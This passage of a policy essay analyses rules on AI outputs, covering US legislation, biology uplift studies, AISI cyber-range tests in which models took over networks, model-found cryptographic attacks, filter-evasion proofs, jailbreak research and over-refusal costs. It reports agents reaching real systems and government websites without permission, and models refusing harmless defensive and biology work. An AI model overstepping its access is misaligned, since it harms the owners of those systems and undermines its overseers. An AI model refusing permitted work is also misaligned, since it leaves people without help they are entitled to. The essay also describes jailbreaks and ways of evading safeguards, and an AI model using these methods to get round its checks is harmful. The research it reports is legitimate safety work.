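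The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its main requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A legislature can't sensibly set a pass mark for a test that nobody has designed, which is a practical reason to keep requirements modest. It can make developers try to design a test and publish what they find, as SB 53 roughly does. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators.

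### American controls on release in 2026

The federal government got involved in June 2026 through an executive order rather than a new statute. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that a licensing system has emerged anyway.

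The main evidence is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, including those living in the United States. The Lawfare essay *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The essay also reports that the models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

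The order was written as a rule on users, but it worked as a ban on release. Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Neither provision sets a standard for what a model may produce. Developers therefore have no test to prepare for and can't know in advance whether their next model will pass, so much of the benefit that Salib expects from output rules is lost. The voluntary framework hasn't given developers a public standard either. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

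By the autumn, the companies were holding models back themselves. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, after its agents reached government websites without permission, and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate.

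The FRONTIER Act, the most developed bill in the House, has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place more duties on larger developers. Developers with more than $1 billion in recent AI spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

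If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require new findings to renew, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. No other federal body could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers more protection than they had in June, although Commerce might still argue that an export control rests on a different ground.

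How far the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) regulates outputs depends on its definitions. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can come from a model that helps people build weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. These are all things a model does, so testing outputs would be the natural way to look for them. But the bill sets no pass mark. The verifier must judge whether safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and must propose its own methods when it applies for a licence.

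The bill also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so developers aren't blamed when a model repeats a chemistry textbook. This exclusion fits poorly with Salib's buffer zone, because a tear gas recipe that anyone can look up would not count as a catastrophic risk, though a verifier could still treat it as a sign of weak safeguards. It is also open to dispute whether the exclusion covers a working protocol that a model assembles from forty scattered public facts, since the protocol itself arguably isn't public.

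The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. If the bill passed, a federal law that includes a power to stop a release would replace much of the American law that now requires frontier developers to plan and report.

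The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass the act before new members take their seats in January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

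Anthropic wants the government to have wider powers. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials stop, or at least discourage, the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), then extended the idea to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

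One objection to testing models at release is that a dangerous model can do harm inside the company that made it, or escape before anyone examines it. Giving officials power over training answers this objection, but they have to act on less evidence. They can't test the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to infer the danger from earlier models, partly trained versions or the computing power involved, which makes the rule closer to one on inputs.

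Amodei's plan is still only a proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some Democrats want to go much further. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the Ban Superintelligence Act would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI and let a new department decide what counts as advanced. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will push Congress towards something narrower.

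## Dangerous outputs in biology and hacking

Whatever Congress passes, officials who want to prevent catastrophes by regulating outputs will have to say which outputs are dangerous. Salib treats this as fairly easy. His first premise, that each harm results directly from a class of outputs, assumes that the output contributes much to the harm and that a regulator or filter can recognise it. It's doubtful how much outputs contribute to harm in biology. They can clearly contribute to harm in hacking, but a dangerous output may look exactly like a useful one.

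### From an answer to a biological attack

Attacking people with a pathogen takes knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a means of release, and a chatbot supplies only text. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the knowledge is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and then spreading the agent.

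A model's answers can matter even when other steps are harder, because the chances of getting through each step multiply. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of finding sound instructions, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 40% chance of releasing the agent effectively. These made-up figures give a 0.8% chance of a successful attack. A model that always provided sound instructions would raise this to 1%. A model that doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 1.6%, although 90% of attackers who reached that step would still fail at it.

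The danger depends on which step a model helps with and how much more it helps than a search engine would. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with other available tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want all debates about releasing models to start from this comparison. They criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for measuring only how well people found information, but gave it credit for including a group that had just the internet.

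### What novices achieved with a model's help

Two studies published in February 2026, one in a laboratory and one on a computer, compared people using large language models (LLMs) with people using only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial, in which 77 novices had LLMs and 76 had only the internet. The researchers' main measure, which they announced in advance, was whether a participant completed all three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together these tasks form the core of reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

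Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These are too few successes to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. A trial of this size would probably miss a real doubling.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who finished the study, 80% of people with models grew cells (51 of 64), against 63% without (40 of 64), a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But people who finish a study may differ from those who drop out, and five independent comparisons have about a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck.

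The study of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

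These results are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure to someone who then contaminates the dish, and a test on a computer wouldn't detect that mistake. I put more weight on the laboratory trial as evidence about attacks, but its models date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. Neither study covers obtaining materials or releasing an agent.

The result about growing cells is awkward for a rule on outputs because, if models do help there, they help with advice that any biology student might need. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this problem. They argued that most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. The outputs that Salib lists, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen, are much easier to recognise, but they may not be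 what a novice most lacks.

Salib could reply that the law doesn't have to block every contribution to an attack. Withholding the recognisable parts would still stop some people, and other rules could deal with the rest, such as requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders or keeping some biology out of the training data. That's reasonable, but the output rule is then one barrier among several, and how much it adds depends on how hard the recognisable parts are to find elsewhere.

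### When the output is the attack

Hacking requires no lab work, and the path from output to harm can be very short. When a model works as an agent, software runs the model's output as commands on a computer, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle. If those commands break into a network, the model has carried out the attack by producing the output.

The best evidence that models can attack computer networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left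 a way in.

In December, AISI published the results of a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results for three OpenAI models were as follows:

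| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts give 95% confidence that the success rate under the same conditions is at least 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

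For this test, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences, but no security staff were monitoring it or responding to attacks. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder already inside the network would, but without any login details. They had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what these models can do.

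The test doesn't establish that a model could rob a well-guarded bank, but it supports Salib's premise much better than the biology studies do. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Nobody had to read the models' outputs and act on them for the models to get in.

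Whether GPT-6.2 Astra would pass a legal test therefore depends on how the statute sets up the test. With safeguards off, it would fail any rule against models that can break into a hardened network. OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", a rating it gives to models that can, for example, plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. It then released the model with stricter safeguards and reserved a version with fewer refusals for approved security workers. A regulator who tested the public version might well reach a different verdict from AISI's, and both could be right.

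### The same text for attacker and defender

AISI broke no law when it let the two Astra models take over its network 23 times, because the network belonged to AISI. Running the same commands, word for word, against a company that hadn't agreed to the test would be a crime.

This is the dual-use argument against output rules, and security work has many examples. An owner can use a report of a software flaw to repair it, and an intruder can use the same report to break in. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several advanced models to search a copy of its own research platform for setup mistakes. The models found a previously unknown mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the maintainers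 of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. AI is helping people find and fix such flaws faster.

The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often use software designed to help security teams test their own defences. The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

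Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like these, with phishing as their main example. A phishing email tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Propaganda presents the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

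They conclude that a model usually can't judge whether a request is safe, because it doesn't have the facts that decide the matter. Rules that rely on its judgement will therefore let harmful requests through and block innocent ones. They think the main defences against misuse belong where attackers put the outputs to use. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

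I find this convincing about phishing but less so about agents. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing in March 2024, mostly about models that return a piece of text and see nothing more. An agent inside a network reads the files, learns whose network it is and sees the effects of each command, so it has much of the context that a chatbot drafting an email lacks. It still can't verify that the owner consented, and attackers can lie about that. But an agent copying a hospital's patient records has more reason to be suspicious than a chatbot asked to write a polite reminder about a deadline.

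### Two sets of cryptographic flaws

Two discoveries in cryptography from 2026 show how much outputs of the same kind can differ depending on context. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves that a website or message is genuine.

HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, had found a much faster attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest keys, the expected number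 of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published everything on 28 July, including code that carries it out. Publication endangered nobody, since no one was using HAWK, and mainly warned the people choosing the standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the internet is moving to new algorithms anyway and could gain confidence in the ones that AI fails to break.

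In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system that people rely on. Soon afterwards, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They didn't disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the newest US standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public, but both companies are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by the middle of 2027.

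In content, these outputs are all mathematical arguments that a cryptographic scheme is weaker than people believed. The important difference was whether anyone used the scheme. This only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the text of an attack normally makes clear which algorithm it attacks, and a regulator can keep a list of widely used algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI are making a similar distinction. They say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on *widely used* cryptography.

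A list would not settle every case. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, which probably protects more data than any other cipher and would be on any such list. But the attack works only on a simplified version that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and it requires the attacker to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of their own choosing. Cryptographers study such versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. A filter that blocked every attack on AES would block this research along with anything dangerous.

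It is also hard to tell whether an attack works. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct, while a filter has to decide in the time a user will wait for a reply. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone could run the code. But when a scheme is in use, a thief could run the same code to break it. The companies that withheld their methods in December avoided helping attackers but left most outsiders unable to check the claim.

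A rule on outputs might not have helped in either case. Both sets of flaws came from models that the companies had not released, as Green (2026) noted about HAWK in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*. A rule that applies only at release would therefore have come too late. A rule that stopped even internal models from producing such attacks would have left the flaws for someone else to find. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research. Salib's kind of rule also doesn't cover decisions about what people publish, such as keeping the December findings secret, because it applies only to what models produce.

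### Theoretical limits of filters

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of a dangerous output, a filter might be unable to apply it. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues treat a filter as a program that must decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning, and prove that no program can decide this correctly in every case. A model's output can itself be a program, and the proof relies on a result known since the 1950s that no general procedure can determine from a program's text how it will behave.

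Glukhov and colleagues also consider a user who gets the model to disguise its answer in a form that the user can decode but the filter can't. They assume that the model can follow such instructions and that the filter lets through text it can't interpret. They add that answers that look harmless individually can together provide harmful help.

A proof that no filter is always right does not rule out filters that are nearly always right. No antivirus program can recognise every possible virus, for much the same mathematical reason, but people still find these programs useful. A developer could also avoid this limit by letting the model choose only from a fixed list of approved answers, which might suit an airline's help desk but would ruin a general assistant.

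*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a result closer to practice. Developers usually want a filter that needs much less computation than the model it protects. The paper proves that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. A harmful prompt can be hidden inside a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. Under similar cryptographic assumptions, the paper also shows that filtering outputs can be just as intractable in some settings.

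These worst-case results show that such models and prompts exist, but they do not show how often a filter will encounter them. The result on prompts also does not apply if a developer uses a filter as powerful as the model. Only measurement can show how often real filters fail. A law requiring a filter to catch every harmful output would be impossible to comply with, but developers might be able to meet a tolerable failure rate set by law.

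Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't provide all the safety, and that the model itself needs good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both approaches have limits. A filter with less computing power than the model might not be able to read the prompt, even if it had full information about the user. The model lacks facts about the user, and even with excellent judgement it wouldn't know who was going to receive an email.

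### Outputs with few honest uses

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is bad whatever anyone does with it. Their example is sexual images of children, and they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the product or its use. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

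Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their own essay suggests how to choose. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that a blanket refusal may still be worthwhile, because honest users lose much less when a model refuses to make nudes than when it refuses to write emails.

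The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose one request in 100,000 for a weapon recipe comes from an attacker, and answering that request adds $10 million to the expected damage. Each answer then costs society $100 on average, so refusing everyone is worthwhile if honest users would lose less than $100 each. For persuasive emails, one user in 100 might be a fraudster who does $20 of damage. That averages 20 cents per request, and most honest users would lose more than that if they were refused. These numbers are illustrative, but a regulator can use the same reasoning to prohibit a class of answers without knowing the purpose of any particular request.

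On this test, detailed instructions for making a nerve agent or a more contagious virus are good candidates for a ban. Few people have a legitimate need for them, those people mostly work for institutions that can vouch for them, and the possible damage is enormous. General advice on growing cells is a poor candidate. Hacking is a harder case because many security teams write code that exploits flaws as part of their daily work, and a ban would deprive defenders of help while attackers switched to other models. The law might still forbid a few things, such as letting an agent break into a power station's controls without proof that the operator had asked for the test. Because that rule depends on consent as well as on the output, somebody would have to check who the user is.

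### Judging accounts instead of answers

A rule can also apply to a whole conversation, or to everything an account has asked for over several months, instead of to each answer separately. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than making a model safe one request at a time. An investigator with hundreds of requests has much more evidence, and can sometimes trace an actual attack back to the account used to prepare it. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor misuse and report it.

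If one account in 10,000 on a service belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain type of question, one such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 3 in 10,000. That is too low to justify suspending anyone. If a user asks ten different questions of this type and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance that the user is an attacker is about 86%. In practice the questions aren't independent, because a virologist who asks one will probably ask the other nine. A company can use such patterns to decide whom to investigate, but they don't prove guilt.

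Companies already do some of this. OpenAI makes its Astra models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and it has made its safeguards better at taking earlier conversations into account. A law could require other companies to do the same, but they would have to keep and search a great many private conversations. The law would also combine a rule on outputs with a rule on users, since whether an answer was lawful could depend on which account received it.

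Many attackers would also escape it. The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks to hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. A reseller can mix many customers' requests in one account, and a model running on the attacker's own machine has no account to monitor.

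## How well safeguards on outputs hold

Even when officials can say which answers are dangerous, developers must stop their models from giving them. Depending on how well they can do this, a strict rule could amount to a ban on capable models or, as Salib hopes, give developers a reason to invest in safety. The best safeguards have improved a great deal since users got around GPT-4's, but the improvement is very uneven.

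### How developers layer their safeguards

Refusal training happens during fine-tuning. The training examples include harmful requests, and the model scores higher for declining them. They also include harmless requests that look similar, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every question that mentions a virus. Some developers use a second model to invent jailbreaks and train the main model to resist them.

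The next layer is classifiers, small models that filter requests and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier checks every conversation for anything related to biology, chemistry or hacking. It sends what it flags to a slower, more capable model, which places the answer in a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity for signs that a harmful answer is coming.

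Developers also watch accounts. OpenAI makes the model stricter for higher-risk accounts and may remove their access to some abilities or ban them. People with a legitimate need can apply to a trusted access programme with fewer restrictions.

These layers help most when each fails on different attacks. OpenAI says this is why, in biology, it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a field. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a single leaked answer is of limited use. If each of ten necessary questions had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The chance is higher if the attacker can keep trying, which is one reason to monitor accounts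 as well as answers.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of filters for Anthropic's Claude models, is the most useful baseline. The researchers started with a list of rules in plain English, which they called a constitution. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, which the researchers used to train two classifiers. One screened requests, and the other scored each answer as the model produced it, so it could stop the answer partway through. To deal with a new threat, the researchers could change the rules and generate new examples.

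The researchers then invited outsiders to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A successful jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six, across all attempts. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

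Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons:

| Measure | Refusal training only | With classifiers added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | Up 0.38 percentage points |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | Up 23.7% |

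The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

These are good results, but the evidence that the safeguards withstand determined attackers and the evidence that they have few drawbacks come from different systems. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the version that refused almost half of all requests. The study also suggests that refusal training achieved little at the time. On a sample of the participants' own prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier on requests cut this to 2%, and adding a second one on answers cut it to 0.5%.

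### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses found in further testing of this first design. Anthropic's replacement judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got at least half the usual detail on more than five of them.

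| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The failure rate fell by about half, but there were only 15 failures across the two tests. Even if the first two designs were equally strong, there would be about a one in four chance that two or fewer of those failures would occur in the smaller test. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is somewhat stronger evidence that the second design was an improvement. Attackers found four for the first design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and only one for the second, after 100 hours.

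The latest version in the study uses signals that the main model already computes while writing its answer, so the first check needs almost no extra computing. The whole version needs less than a fortieth of the computing of the design in the second row. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions about as fully as an unprotected model would. That is encouraging, but nobody in the paid programme found such a jailbreak for the two-stage design in the third row either, and experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

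Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they applied two attacks that had worked on the first design, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker with no training would struggle to spot the extra mistakes. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks reduce accuracy much less than others, and people will look for those.

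### The newest models

By September 2026, refusal training was no longer the weak layer, at least at OpenAI. On prompts designed to draw out the most serious biological help, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the time with no classifiers running, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On hacking prompts, the rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so the model hadn't just learned one attacker's methods.

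An outside test found a smaller gain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. China's standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% for questions that should be refused and a maximum of 5% for questions that should not. If those limits applied to SecureBio's questions, Astra would miss the first and just meet the second. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and the answers SecureBio wanted blocked vary in how dangerous they are. Still, it shows that a model can miss a pass mark that sounds lenient when specialists write the test.

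OpenAI also hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks, and they found none that met its criteria for severity. Its own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacking software, and OpenAI then blocked them. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, one of its newest models, but does not claim that none exists.

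### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

Companies have an interest in reporting that their safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides a check on their claims, because the institute has attacked many companies' systems itself. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these jailbreaks produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

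The effort needed to break safeguards has risen sharply for the best-protected systems. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. A novice would presumably need much longer. Seven hours is still only one working day, though, and the comparison doesn't show how well safeguards on models from late 2026 would hold.

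Other harms have received much less protection. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports from the UK AI Security Institute's work that an attack took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This is partly because developers build some of their filters for only one subject. Subjects with few honest uses are also easier to block, which supports the earlier argument for narrow bans on content such as nerve agent recipes. Protection also varies between developers. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent releases, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak.

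The institute found almost no connection between how intelligent a model is and how well it resists attacks. Differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much the company had invested in its defences. This is some of the best evidence for Salib's claim that developers need a legal reason to spend more, because it suggests that those with weak safeguards could do much better with methods their competitors already use.

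A ban on releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would have blocked the release of every system the institute tested. A law could instead require a model to withstand a set amount of expert effort, much as testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist someone with tools. The amount would need frequent revision, because automated attackers can now find in an afternoon jailbreaks that once took a person weeks, and a jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find may take five minutes to copy. A developer that runs its own service can block a published jailbreak within days, so a sensible rule might also cover how quickly developers respond.

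### The cost of wrongful refusals

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose one exchange in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon. A filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges flags 500 per million, and at least 499 of those come from innocent people. Flagging them may be justified if it stops a weapon, but they are mostly biologists, doctors and security staff.

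Anthropic's Fable 5 had broader filters. When one flagged a question, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately set the filters to catch too much. The figure isn't comparable with 0.05%, since it counts whole sessions and covers more than weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut switches to the older model on biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, so the earlier filters had presumably been catching many of those. For hacking, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepted that this would block some harmless work.

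Security work shows the cost most clearly. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed useful defensive tasks under its normal safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders:

| Task | Normal safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A defender without approval therefore gets almost no help with either task. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, but OpenAI is expanding access in phases. OpenAI also warns that its checks may pause or stop work that seems unrelated to security, especially during long agent runs.

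The blogger thezvi defends this sort of caution in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without the filters, Anthropic would have given the public neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Everyone would then have had the weaker Opus model all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good defence of a company that has to choose between filtering a model and withholding it. It is less useful to a legislator, because the law would determine how good the filters must be before a release, and so how often companies face that choice.

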